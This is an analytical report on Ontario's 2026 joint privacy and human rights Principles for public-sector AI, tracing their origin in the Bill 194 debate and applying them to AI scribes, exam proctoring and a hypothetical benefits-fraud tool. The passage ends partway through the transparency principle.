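# Ontario's joint Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence

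## How the principles came about, and their link to Bill 194

The *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the Principles) are six standards for the use of AI by public institutions in the Canadian province of Ontario. Two public bodies published them jointly on January 21, 2026: the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC). An AI system, on their account, should be valid and reliable, safe, privacy protective, human rights affirming, transparent, and accountable. They wrote the Principles for the provincial government and for the broader public sector, meaning publicly funded bodies outside the ministries, such as hospitals, universities and school boards. (The provincial government has six AI principles of its own, which it advertises on its page *Strengthening cyber security and building trust in the public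 sector*. That is a separate list.)

The six principles began as a proposal for legislation. In 2024 the IPC and OHRC both asked the legislature to write them into Bill 194, a bill on cyber security, AI and privacy in the public sector, but a legislative committee voted down the opposition's attempts to add them. The Principles are instead guidance, which the IPC and OHRC "strongly encourage" institutions to adopt. Both bodies say they will base their own assessments of how institutions adopt AI on the concepts in the Principles.

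### The two bodies and their terms

The IPC is an independent officer of the legislature who oversees Ontario's access and privacy laws. The main ones are the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), for provincial institutions, and its municipal counterpart (MFIPPA). The OHRC promotes and protects rights under the Ontario Human Rights Code (the Code), the province's anti-discrimination law. *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024) describes the Code as quasi-constitutional, meaning that all other Ontario laws and programs must be consistent with it.

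AI brings the two mandates together because fixing one problem can leave the other unsolved. Removing names from a dataset helps protect privacy, but a model trained on that dataset can still treat groups unequally, as the two bodies pointed out in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023).

The principles take their definition of an AI system from the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (EDSTA), the statute that Bill 194 created. It covers any machine-based system that, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, draws inferences from its input to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The government can add other systems by regulation. The definition is consistent with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)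 and is very broad. The IPC and OHRC list spam filters alongside large language models and automated decision-making, so the same six standards apply to a hospital's spam filter and a program that selects welfare recipients for fraud checks.

Institutions should assess a system against the relevant principles at each of five stages of its life:

1. **Design, data and modelling.** Developers set the objectives, collect and check data, and train or calibrate a model.
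2. **Verification and validation.** They test the model against its objectives, for instance by counting false positives and false negatives.
3. **Deployment.** The system goes into use.
4. **Operation and monitoring.** Staff use the outputs and watch performance, and operators can send the system back to an earlier stage.
5. **Decommissioning.** The institution retires the system but keeps it, its data and its past outputs for as long as the law requires, so that it can still explain what it did.

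What an institution has to assess depends on whether it is a developer, provider or user, but these roles are loosely defined. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, including by training it, or puts one on the market. "Developer" has no separate definition, and the definition of provider seems to include developers. A user is a staff member or agent who works with a system without having designed or supplied it. Read literally, a nurse who relies on a purchased triage tool is a user but the hospital that bought it is not, although the two bodies plainly intend to cover the hospital too.

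### From five matters to six principles

In their statement of May 25, 2023, the IPC and OHRC asked the Ontario government for binding and detailed rules on AI. They commended the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework, which Ontario had proposed in 2021, as a foundation for those rules. They noted that neither the European Union's proposed AI Act nor the federal Bill C-27 would cover Ontario's public sector. They said the rules had to address safety, privacy, accountability, transparency (including access to information) and human rights. They did not list whether a system works as a separate item, but they warned about institutions that fail to evaluate AI adequately before and after adopting it.

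The government tabled Bill 194 on May 13, 2024. Six weeks later, the IPC's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) included the sixth principle, "valid and reliable", and put it first. The IPC wanted AI technologies to meet independent testing standards before public bodies adopted them, and wanted that testing to be the basis for every other statutory obligation. This makes sense, since an institution can hardly judge whether a system is safe or fair without knowing whether it works as intended. In 2026 the two bodies dropped the ranking and called all six principles equally important. They kept the advice to test before deployment, so the practical difference may be small.

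The IPC presented its list as a summary of international agreement. It cited the OECD's AI Principles, a United Nations agreement on AI ethics, the G7's Hiroshima Process principles, the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, federal Canadian principles and a Colorado statute, and found their common ground already reflected in the 2023 statement. This was somewhat overstated, since the statement had named five matters. The IPC did not credit the list to any one of these models. In 2026 the two bodies again cited the OECD, G7 and EU documents, this time saying that the Principles complement them. The OHRC's announcement, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026), describes the Principles as aligned with them. The two bodies acknowledge borrowing only specific elements, namely the definition from EDSTA, the life cycle from an OECD book, and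 a checklist of technical records from the European Parliament's research service.

The OHRC backed the same six-part list on November 14, 2024, the day committee hearings on the bill opened. Its main complaint was that Bill 194 did not mention human rights. It cited American health systems whose risk scores led them to give fewer resources to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, and the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithmic system and wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child benefit fraud. It also wanted the government to make policing and social assistance focus areas of the bill, alongside schools, children's aid societies and hospitals.

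### What the IPC asked for, and what came back

Five of the IPC's 2024 recommendations bear directly on AI. All five would have changed the statute.

| No. | What the IPC wanted in the Act (2024) | What the Principles contain (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A purpose clause naming the six principles and calling for compliance reviews independent of government | The six principles, without the legal effect of a purpose clause |
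| 2 | A clause confirming the IPC's existing powers over bodies subject to the Act | Institutions "should" be subject to an independent body with power to enforce; no body named |
| 10 | The principles in statute, with detail left to regulations or standards | All six, as guidance |
| 11 | A risk-based framework, with stricter oversight of higher-risk systems | No tiers; one sentence distinguishes "high-risk" automated decisions, with no definition |
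| 12 | A list of prohibited uses | No list |

The IPC asked for a purpose clause because the bill's privacy commitments were in its preamble, which has no force of law and which courts can interpret inconsistently. Guidance has no force of law either, so the return of the six principles in 2026 restores their content but achieves little of what recommendations 1 and 10 were meant to do.

The IPC had already made risk tiers a lower priority. In her speaking notes, *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, Commissioner Patricia Kosseim asked the committee to concentrate on recommendations 1, 2, 10 and 12. Under the Principles, a person should be able to choose a human decision maker in place of a high-risk automated process, but only to have the decision reviewed where the risk is not high. The lack of risk tiers still causes trouble in 2026 because each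 institution has to work out for itself which processes are high-risk.

The IPC had taken its examples of prohibited uses from the EU's AI Act: harmful subliminal manipulation, social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and predicting crime from profiling alone. Most of these would be hard to reconcile with the Principles, but an institution would have to reach that conclusion by applying general standards to its own project.

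### The argument over leaving the rules to regulation

Todd McCarthy, the minister who sponsored Bill 194, defended its design at the hearing on November 14 (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP054*, 2024). He argued that AI and cyber attacks change so fast that the government has to be "nimble and agile", and that the power to make regulations would let it keep up. He promised to publish proposed regulations on a public registry and to involve the IPC, and noted that he would answer to the legislature for the results. He also said the bill already embodied core principles, including "no AI in secret" and human judgment as a check on machines.

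Kosseim accepted part of this. She told the committee that regulations suit technical standards, which need room to evolve, but that a few undisputed principles belong in the statute, where they would give institutions certainty and set limits on later rules. Her office's submission had also cited the federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as a warning, because Ottawa had likewise deferred to regulation at first and had to change course after heavy criticism.

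The need for flexibility is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to leave out the six principles, which name no technology and would not go out of date when a new model is released. Nabilah Chowdhury of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, who supported the bill and urged the government to move quickly, recommended a principles-based approach because Ontario would not need to amend the law often.

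The committee went through the bill clause by clause on November 21, as the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024) records. Chris Glover of the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP) moved a series of amendments that drew on the IPC's submission. Amendment 1 would have confirmed the IPC's oversight powers. Brian Riddell, a government member, replied that the IPC already had oversight and that further powers would limit the government's flexibility. His colleague Will Bouma objected to oversight by an unelected official and suggested that the commissioner resign and run for office. Glover answered that the clause only confirmed that the commissioner's existing powers applied, but the committee rejected the amendment.

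Amendment 4 would have required the minister to develop a governance framework containing the principles, but it lost by six votes to one. Riddell considered it complicated and thought it largely duplicated existing frameworks. He had some grounds for calling it complicated, since the NDP had added matters of its own, such as storing data in Ontario and supporting Ontario creators.

Amendment 12, the list of prohibited uses, lost by the same margin. Riddell objected that the bans would hinder beneficial uses of AI. I think most readers would agree with him about the text as drafted, because the first item on the list was "automated decision making", with no qualification.

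That would have banned far more than the IPC's four examples. Members could not narrow it in committee because the House had put the bill under time allocation, which barred new amendments there. A final NDP amendment would have put the principles into the preamble, but the chair ruled it out of order.

The two sides disagreed about human rights, and even about what witnesses had said on the subject. Glover said no witness had opposed a statement of principles. Brian Saunderson, for the government, named Charles Finlay of the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, as a witness who thought it unnecessary to embed the Code's principles in the Act. Saunderson also argued that the Code already prevails over other Ontario statutes. Glover replied that the government had overridden the Code before, but a legislature could override a principle in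 EDSTA just as easily. The OHRC gave a better answer, agreeing that the Code has primacy but still wanting specific protections to prevent harm from AI before it happens.

### What the Act does about AI

Bill 194 passed third reading and received royal assent on November 25, 2024, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024). The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of EDSTA into force on January 29, 2025.

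EDSTA could apply broadly. Its "public sector entities" are the institutions under FIPPA (except the legislature itself) and MFIPPA, plus children's aid societies and school boards. Using AI includes using a publicly available system, so using a free chatbot can count. The AI provisions are in sections 5 to 8.

Section 5 applies only to entities that a regulation names ("prescribes", in the Act's terms), and only when they use or intend to use AI in prescribed circumstances. These entities must inform the public about their use of the AI system, set up an accountability framework, take prescribed steps to manage risk, follow any other prescribed requirements, and avoid prohibited uses. Regulations also specify what these duties require.

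Section 6 applies to its own prescribed entities in its own prescribed circumstances. Those entities must disclose information about their use of AI and ensure that an individual oversees that use and provides further information. This is close to a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person oversees an AI system and can intervene while it runs, but section 6 does not itself give the overseer the power to do so.

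Section 7 lets the cabinet make all these regulations, including exemptions from the duty to inform the public. Section 8 lets the minister set technical standards. Both powers are optional and neither has a deadline. The minister can also issue binding directives on cyber security and children's technology without making a regulation, but the Act does not allow this for AI.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to rank patients in its emergency department. Section 5 requires it to publish information and manage risks only if a regulation names both the hospital and that kind of use. Privacy law and the Code apply either way. No such regulation was in place when the Act came into force, so none of its AI duties applied.

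Even with regulations, sections 12 and 13 would limit the consequences of a breach. Under section 12, the Act creates no private law duty of care, so a patient whom the model ranked wrongly could not base a negligence claim on a duty under EDSTA. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision. If an agency cut someone's benefits with the help of a system it had unlawfully failed to disclose, that failure would not undo the cut, though the person might still have a case under other law. EDSTA also contains no offences or fines. The IPC objected in June 2024 that the bill had no enforcement provisions or consequences for non-compliance, but the legislature did not add any.

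### The regulations of 2026

The Government of Ontario made two regulations under EDSTA on March 12, 2026, and both took effect on July 1, as BLG's *Ontario introduces cyber and educational technology regulations* (2026) set out in advance. *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) deals with cyber security at hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. They must designate a contact person, assess the maturity of their cyber security every two years, and report critical incidents within 72 hours of confirming them. *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026) applies only to school boards, which must give a plain-language written notice when they share a student's personal digital information with a third-party software application. An AI tutoring program could trigger that notice on the same terms as any other app.

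Neither regulation puts the Act's AI duties into effect. The government's guide, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, lists these two regulations and none on AI. *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an OECD analyst's entry in the organisation's policy database dated September 9, 2026, also names no AI regulation, and describes the Act's expected benefits as conditional on whether "regulations are approved".

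*Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) reports that Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, had called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell" at a conference that spring. He advised that, until detailed rules exist, organizations should look to the Principles and to those that privacy commissioners across Canada have issued.

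## Valid and reliable, safe, and privacy protective

The Principles use "must" for some demands and "should" for others. The document is guidance, so "must" has no legal force of its own. It expresses a stronger expectation than "should", and in places it restates an existing legal duty, such as complying with privacy law. The IPC and OHRC do not explain how they chose between the two words.

A hospital that adopts an AI scribe is a good test case for the Principles, because the IPC published guidance on scribes a week after them, on January 28, 2026. AI scribes use speech recognition and language processing to summarize patients' visits, and some also draft referral letters, according to the law firm DWW's *New Guidance Released on Use of AI Scribes by Health Information Custodians*. Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner publishes new guidance for AI scribes in healthcare sector* reports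 that the IPC's news release ties this guidance to the Principles. Like the Principles, the guidance is not binding, but the Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA), Ontario's health privacy law, still applies to the hospital.

### Valid and reliable

AI systems must give valid, reliable and accurate outputs for the purposes they serve. The explanation adds a fourth quality, robustness.

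| Quality | Meaning in the Principles | Example of a test for a scribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The system must meet independent testing standards, and objective evidence must show that it fulfils the requirements of a specified use | Do the draft notes match recordings of the visits, with no invented symptoms or missing drugs? |
| Reliable | It must perform consistently over a specified period, in the environments where staff will use it | Does the error rate hold steady from week to week in this clinic? |
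| Robust | It must keep up that performance in other conditions, particularly where outcomes may differ for Ontario's diverse communities | Does it cope with noise, accents, speech impairments and interpreters? |
| Accurate | People can reasonably accept its results as true, which also depends on good input data | Is the note still right when the microphone misses a sentence? |

A scribe can be reliable without being valid. If it leaves out the dosage every time, it is perfectly consistent and useless for prescribing.

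The principles recommend, but do not require, that a system pass validity and reliability assessments before deployment and that institutions repeat these assessments regularly. The lack of a requirement matters little in practice, since nobody can prove that a system is reliable without testing it.

A bigger difficulty is that the two bodies don't name any "independent testing standards". In 2024 the IPC expected regulations to supply the details, but no AI regulation exists. It is also unclear whether "independent" means that an outside body writes the standard or that an outside tester applies it. A hospital could start from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the IPC cited in 2024 as an example of a risk-based approach. That framework defines the four qualities in very similar words, but it is voluntary and sets no pass marks,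 so the hospital would still have to decide how many errors per hundred notes it can accept. It would do best to set that limit before the test and have someone other than the vendor run the test on local visits.

The hospital can also use assessments by others, such as those used to compile a government list of approved vendors. But health providers must still do their own due diligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation on campus mental health by IPC policy advisor Minutti (2026). Clinicians must also check each note before it enters the patient's record, a requirement in the guidance that Aird & Berlis' *The Rise of AI Scribes* highlights. They are likely to catch an invented symptom more often than a missing one.

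The IPC's June 2024 draft was much shorter. It said technologies "should have to meet" independent standards and should be shown to work in the environments where institutions use them. The 2026 version says they "must" meet independent standards, and it adds the definitions, the reference to diverse communities and the warning about poor input data.

### Safe

Institutions must develop, acquire, adopt and govern AI to prevent harm that infringes human rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. They should also monitor it to support human life, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment. This covers more than human rights, since environmental damage does not always infringe someone's rights, but the Principles don't explain how to measure or rank the harms. Even an AI scribe can cause several of them. A wrong dose in a note endangers a patient's health,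 and a wrong remark about fitness for work could cost the patient disability benefits.

Institutions should confirm throughout a system's life that it can withstand unexpected events and deliberate attacks. This includes showing that it has robust cyber security and safeguards for privacy and human rights. They should also comprehensively assess each new use. A hospital that has tested its scribe on visit notes should assess it again before letting it draft referral letters. A vendor's update may not count as a "new use", but it can change the error rate just as much, so the hospital would have to rely on its regular validity tests to catch the change.

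Safe systems must also make it clear when they are producing unexpected outputs. This is hard for an AI scribe, because an invented symptom reads as fluently as a real one. Linking each sentence of the note to the matching passage of the transcript would be a partial substitute.

When a system becomes unsafe, institutions should turn it off, temporarily or permanently, and they must review any negative effects on individuals and groups. The review is oddly the firmer demand, even though switching off prevents further harm. One possible reason is that switching off can also do harm, for instance if a clinic has booked more patients because it expects an AI scribe to write the notes. The IPC's scribe checklist, which Torkin Manes' *Responsible Use of AI Scribes in the Health Care Sector* summarizes, also covers monitoring for bias and safety and pausing or deactivating a harmful scribe. The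 Principles set no threshold for "unsafe", so a hospital needs to decide for itself when to turn a system off, and it needs staff who can still write notes by hand.

In the 2024 draft, the IPC wanted systems "configured" to support life, health, economic security and the environment. The 2026 text changes this to "monitored", which requires less of designers but suits a hospital that buys its software and cannot configure much of it. The 2026 text also adds the reassessment of new uses, the shutdown and the review of negative effects to the draft's safety paragraph.

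### Privacy protective

The privacy principle calls for privacy by design, meaning that developers build in protections from the start. Its strongest requirements are that institutions have clear lawful authority to collect, process, keep and use personal information, that they comply with privacy law, and that systems protect that information from unauthorized access. Systems must also include measures to adjust training data to reduce bias and keep outputs accurate.

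For a scribe, lawful authority generally means consent. Minutti explains that no provision of PHIPA explicitly lets a scribe collect, use or disclose health information without consent. This is stricter than usual, because, as BLG (2026) points out, health providers do not normally ask patients to agree to the technology that processes their records. Patients have to understand that AI will record the visit, what information it collects, how vendors are involved, and the main risks and benefits. The Principles call only for institutions to tell people whether and when an AI system uses their personal information, and for what purpose.

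Institutions should use only the personal information that the purpose requires (data minimization). They should also reduce their need for large volumes of it, for example through de-identification (removing or masking identifying details) or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones). In an endnote, the IPC and OHRC concede that AI makes these limits harder to keep, because systems often need large and varied datasets, developers reuse data for training, a model can retain what it learned after its developer deletes the data, and AI can sometimes re-identify people in anonymized records. The scribe guidance therefore restricts secondary uses, such as training by vendors, and expects de-identification to leave a "very low" risk, according to Mondaq's *What Health Organizations Need to Know About the New AI Scribe Guidelines*.

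Where appropriate, people should also be able to see and correct their personal information, including what an AI system has generated about them. A patient whose medical note wrongly records heavy drinking could ask the hospital to correct it.

The right of review helps people only after an automated decision, while the opt-out lets them have a human decide from the start if the process is high-risk and can materially affect their well-being. The two bodies don't define "high risk" but point to impact assessments as a way to identify risks. An institution that rates its system as high-risk should keep human decision makers available. A scribe that only drafts notes probably falls outside the rule because a clinician makes the decisions, though patients can still refuse consent.

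The IPC's 2024 draft offered an opt-out "where appropriate", without distinguishing levels of risk. The new version guarantees a review but limits the opt-out to high-risk cases. It no longer explicitly calls for all inferences about individuals to be protected as personal information. It adds data minimization, de-identification and synthetic data, and rights of access and correction.

All these steps assume that the hospital chose the system, which is not always the case. DWW's *An Otter Disaster* describes a physician who left an Ontario hospital in 2023 but whose personal email address stayed on the invitation list for a recurring meeting. In 2024 he used that address to open an account with the transcription service Otter.ai, which then recorded and transcribed a meeting about patients. The hospital responded by blocking AI scribes at its firewall. The IPC also advised it to ask for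 deletion of the patient information, audit how it removes departing staff, and enforce virtual lobbies so that a host has to admit each participant.

### The McMaster University decision

The IPC had applied several of these privacy requirements to an AI system already in use two years before the Principles. Kosseim investigated exam software at McMaster University after a student complained about it in January 2021, and she published her findings in the IPC's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024).

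McMaster adopted two programs from the company Respondus during the pandemic. LockDown Browser stops students from searching the web or opening files during an exam, and collects little more than a name and course number. Respondus Monitor records students through their webcams, captures their photo identification, and uses AI to analyze facial expression, posture, gaze and speech. It sends the instructor a report of suspicious moments. Instructors needed permission from the Academic Integrity Office to see a recording. McMaster told the IPC that it had reviewed recordings in two investigations since 2020 and charged the students with misconduct in both.

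FIPPA allows an institution to collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorizes it, if law enforcement will use it, or if it is necessary to the proper administration of a lawfully authorized activity. McMaster's statute lets it hold exams but does not mention collecting this kind of information, so the case depended on whether the collection was necessary. The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled in 2007 that information is not necessary if it is merely helpful, and that an institution must achieve its purpose another way if it can.

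Kosseim found that both programs passed the necessity test. Monitor collected only what it needed to work, and she accepted that this made the collection necessary for online proctoring, even after the pandemic. This is a generous reading of the test. Once we accept the use of the tool, almost anything it needs counts as necessary, and it becomes largely irrelevant whether McMaster could have used another method. The university was already advising instructors to consider take-home exams and projects. Kosseim did reject McMaster's claim that it could use online proctoring "irrespective of necessity", and said the claim troubled her.

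McMaster did break the law in other ways. It had scattered its notice to students across several web pages. Its contract also let Respondus use samples of the recordings to improve its product and share them with contracted researchers. McMaster called this data anonymized, but Kosseim held that a video of a student is personal information even without a name. (A recording of a patient's voice could raise the same problem for a scribe vendor.) Respondus had publicly said that it did not use data from the European Union or California for this purpose, so it could evidently provide the service without using students' data that way.

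She recommended that McMaster put its notice in one clear statement, have Respondus delete its data at least once a year, and get a written undertaking that the company would stop using recordings for product improvement without students' consent. If Respondus did not promptly give and act on that undertaking, she said, McMaster should stop using Monitor until it had a better contract. She gave the university six months to report back.

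Because no Ontario law specifically governed public-sector AI, Kosseim offered further "guardrails" as advice. She recommended that McMaster carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, consult students from diverse communities, check where the training data came from, watch for biased results and give students an informal way to contest a flag. The university agreed to use the federal government's assessment tool.

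She also wanted all students to be able to choose an in-person exam. The Principles would not clearly give them that choice, since McMaster could argue that the process is not high-risk, or that it is not an automated decision because an instructor reviews every flag.

### Minimizing data and testing across groups

Kosseim cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often. Respondus's own study had found a higher error rate for the darkest skin tones in poor lighting. To check for this among its own students, McMaster would need to know their race or skin tone, which it does not need to run an exam. Similarly, a hospital would need to record which patients have an accent or a speech impairment to find out whether its scribe makes more mistakes with them.

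The Principles say that institutions should keep personal information to a minimum and that systems must perform well for diverse communities. These aims conflict even within the privacy principle, which also requires measures against bias in training data. The IPC and OHRC rank all six principles equally and give no rule for such cases. One could argue from the wording that testing takes priority, since robustness is a "must" and data minimization a "should", but lawful authority is also a firm requirement.

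The best approach is probably to treat testing as a separate purpose. Data minimization then limits the hospital to the information the test needs, which can include a patient's first language or disability. The legal basis for this is less certain, because under the necessity test in the McMaster case, a public institution would have to show that it could not run an adequate test with less information or in another way.

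The alternatives all have drawbacks. Respondus did not need students' details for its study because it used Casual Conversations, a dataset that Facebook made from videos of paid participants. But the results are weak evidence of how the software performs for a McMaster student in a badly lit bedroom. Synthetic data represents a group only as well as the real data it was based on, and de-identification may remove details that the test needs.

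A hospital could instead recruit volunteers, store their details apart from their medical records and delete them after calculating the error rates. But small groups give weak evidence. If 20 volunteers have a speech impairment and the scribe makes no serious error in any of their notes, the true error rate for such patients could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 3%, the hospital would need error-free notes for about 100 such volunteers, so it would have to collect sensitive information about five times as many people.

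## Human rights affirming, transparent, and accountable

Under the human rights principle, institutions must prevent discrimination, remedy it effectively, and make sure that everyone can share in the benefits of AI. The IPC and OHRC suggest that institutions look for systemic discrimination on grounds the Code protects, such as race, disability, age and citizenship, while designing and deploying a system.

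### Human rights affirming

The Principles set a standard of substantive equality but do not define it. In Canadian human rights law, the term means equality in effect, whereas formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. The *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024), a questionnaire from the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission for organizations that build or use AI, gives the example of an employer who requires all staff to work on Friday evenings. The rule is the same for everyone but burdens employees who have religious observances at that time. This is adverse impact discrimination, which can breach Ontario's Human Rights Code even if it is unintentional.

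For the same reason, the IPC and OHRC advise institutions to avoid the "uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups". Law professor Teresa Scassa lists this caution among the regulators' expectations in *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*. In the OHRC's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, a January 2026 letter to the head of Ontario's public service, the two commissioners explained that without such a provision, people who build or use AI might mistake uniform treatment for substantive equality.

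A sensible reading of this advice is that an institution should not assume a system works equally well for everyone just because it applies the same rules to everyone. Institutions could not follow the advice literally, since a hospital cannot run a different spam filter for each community it serves. In practice, an institution would measure errors by group, fix the causes of any differences, and offer an alternative to people whom the system serves badly. For instance, a service that uses an app to rank clients by urgency may need another method for people who cannot use the app because of a disability.

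The Principles also cover the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution and, unlike the Code, binds only government. Governments must respect freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and association. Their AI systems must not "unduly target" people who take part in public or social movements, or surveil marginalized communities so heavily that they cannot freely associate.

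Police use of facial recognition on footage of a demonstration is an obvious case. "Unduly" presumably allows police to search a crowd for a particular suspect, but the IPC and OHRC do not say where the limit is. Better accuracy would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a system that identifies every protester correctly may deter more people from attending. The OHRC's 2024 written submission, *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, raises a related concern about predictive policing. Crime data from discriminatory policing can send officers back to neighbourhoods they already over-police.

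### A benefits-fraud tool and the Dutch affair

In an invented example, an Ontario agency uses a tool to flag benefit applications for possible fraud, and 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority.

| Applicants | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 260 | 2.6% |

The tool wrongly flags minority applicants four times as often as others, though the vendor could truthfully advertise that it wrongly flags only 2.6% of applicants overall. Minority applicants make up 10% of applicants but receive 31% of the wrongful flags. Chance cannot plausibly explain this, because if the tool treated both groups alike, we would expect about 26 wrongful flags in the minority, give or take 10.

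A flag is also weaker evidence against a minority applicant. Suppose that 1% of each group really commits fraud and that the tool catches all of it. It then flags 90 minority applicants, of whom 10 are guilty, and 270 others, of whom 90 are guilty. So a flag is right one time in nine for the minority and one time in three for everyone else. (Real systems can do about as badly. In Denmark, the OHRC told the government, only 8% of roughly 50,000 welfare-fraud investigations ended in any punishment.)

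The tool can produce this result without data on ethnicity. It might flag anyone whose name is spelled differently in two government databases, which is more common for names transliterated from another alphabet. The agency could then fix the problem without sorting applicants by ethnicity, either by improving the name matching for everyone or by having a clerk compare the documents before a mismatch counts as a warning sign.

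The agency could instead require a higher score to flag minority applicants. This could itself breach the Code, because the agency would investigate some applicants but not others with the same score, based on their ethnicity. The Code permits special programs to relieve disadvantage, but the Law Commission and OHRC give examples such as promoting the hiring of women in tech, and warn that exceptions are rare. A fraud tool is not meant to advance a disadvantaged group, so I doubt it would qualify.

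In other cases the Code requires different treatment. For instance, organizations must accommodate needs related to disability or religion unless this would cause undue hardship. The Principles do not mention special programs or accommodation, so an institution that relied on them alone would not learn which kinds of different treatment are lawful.

The Dutch child-benefit affair, which the OHRC cited to the legislature in 2024, involved a more direct kind of discrimination. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The ban on discrimination would have applied to this model, but the warning against uniform use would not have helped,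 since the model already treated groups differently.

When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended its benefits and investigated it. A missing signature could lead to a demand to repay large sums at once. Officials also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to pursue families whether or not the accusations were correct. The authorities falsely accused some 40,000 parents of fraud, according to DutchNews (2025). The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

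Amnesty International attributes the affair to harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law as well as to the model. A fairer model would have selected different families, but the tax authorities could still have ruined them over a missing signature. An Ontario agency should therefore examine what happens to the people a model flags as closely as it examines the model's error rates.

It should also ask whether to use such a tool at all. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism called in May 2026 for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling. According to Delta's *Commission*, the commission later repeated the recommendation and pointed to fraud checks on student grants that had mainly targeted students from migrant backgrounds. The IPC and OHRC, by contrast, would accept a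 fraud tool if the institution could prevent it from discriminating.

### The human rights impact assessment

The IPC and OHRC recommend a human rights impact assessment before an institution uses a system. They refer readers to the questionnaire that the OHRC published in November 2024 with the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency. An organization should complete the questionnaire when it first explores the idea for a system, before release, within 90 days of any material change, and once a year. Part A assesses the system, and Part B covers ways to reduce harm.

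For the invented fraud tool, the agency would first state the tool's purpose, whom it might harm, and whether the agency could meet the same goal without AI. It would then find the tool high-risk, because the tool's flags influence decisions and the questionnaire lists fraud detection in government services as a sensitive area. Next, it would check whom the tool flags and whether any factor, such as the spelling of names, correlates with a protected ground.

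The questionnaire sets no threshold for a disparity, but the pattern must be significant and not the result of chance. High-risk systems should have no discrimination or bias. A fourfold gap clearly counts, but a gap between 2% and 2.3% would be much harder to judge because chance could easily produce it among 1,000 minority applicants.

Finally, the agency would consider whether the law permits the difference. A "justifiable reason" requires evidence that using another system, or none, would cause undue hardship. Without such evidence, the tool belongs in category VI, the most serious, where the advice is to consider limiting or abandoning it.

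Unfortunately, the scoring rules do not produce that result. Question 21 asks whether inclusion in the results harms people, and the agency would have to answer yes. But a yes to any of questions 20 to 22 puts a discriminatory system in category V, which is for systems that qualify for an exception. A note under question 22 also says that differential treatment is "likely not discrimination" if there is no justifiable reason for it. These are evidently drafting errors, but an agency that wanted to keep its tool could exploit them.

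An organization could also avoid scrutiny through its choice of metric. Part B lists six measures of fairness and asks the organization to explain which one it used. Comparing false positive rates would reveal the problem with the fraud tool, but "equal opportunity" would not, because it compares the share of real fraud the tool catches in each group, which is 100% for both in the example. However, the Law Commission and OHRC warn that such metrics cannot replace an analysis under human rights law.

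No Canadian law specifically required AI impact assessments when Lindsay and Thomas (2025) wrote *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* for the Law Commission. They acknowledged that a superficial assessment can become a box-ticking exercise, and that even a good one produces a document that no one is bound to act on. Completing the questionnaire also does not protect an organization from liability. Groups that audit AI told the OHRC that organizations often overlook bias because they lack the knowledge to review for it (OHRC, *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy*, 2025).

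The Netherlands has had a similar debate over whether to make assessments compulsory. Its state commission developed a self-assessment in which public bodies spend four group sessions looking for unfair treatment in their own procedures. DutchNews (2026) reports that parliament passed a motion that all public service providers should use it, but the home affairs minister refused to make it compulsory.

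### Transparent

AI systems must be visible, understandable, explainable and traceable. To see how these requirements differ, suppose the agency replaces its fraud tool with a commercial language model that reads benefit files and suggests which to investigate. The vendor keeps the model's training data and technical settings secret.

| Quality | What it involves | What the agency can do with the secret model |
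| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | A plain-language public account of the system and its effects, the sources of any personal data used to train or run it, and notice to people who encounter AI or its output | Give notice and describe the use, but not name the sources of personal data in the training set |
| Understandable | An account of how the technology operates and why errors may occur | Explain language models in general, and record the errors it finds |
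| Explainable | The process and reasons behind the system's outputs, in detail that suits the audience | Ask the model for a reason, which may not match how it actually produced the output |
| Traceable | Records of the model, its training and validation data, and its performance in use | Log versions, prompts, files, outputs and errors, but not the training data or the vendor's settings |

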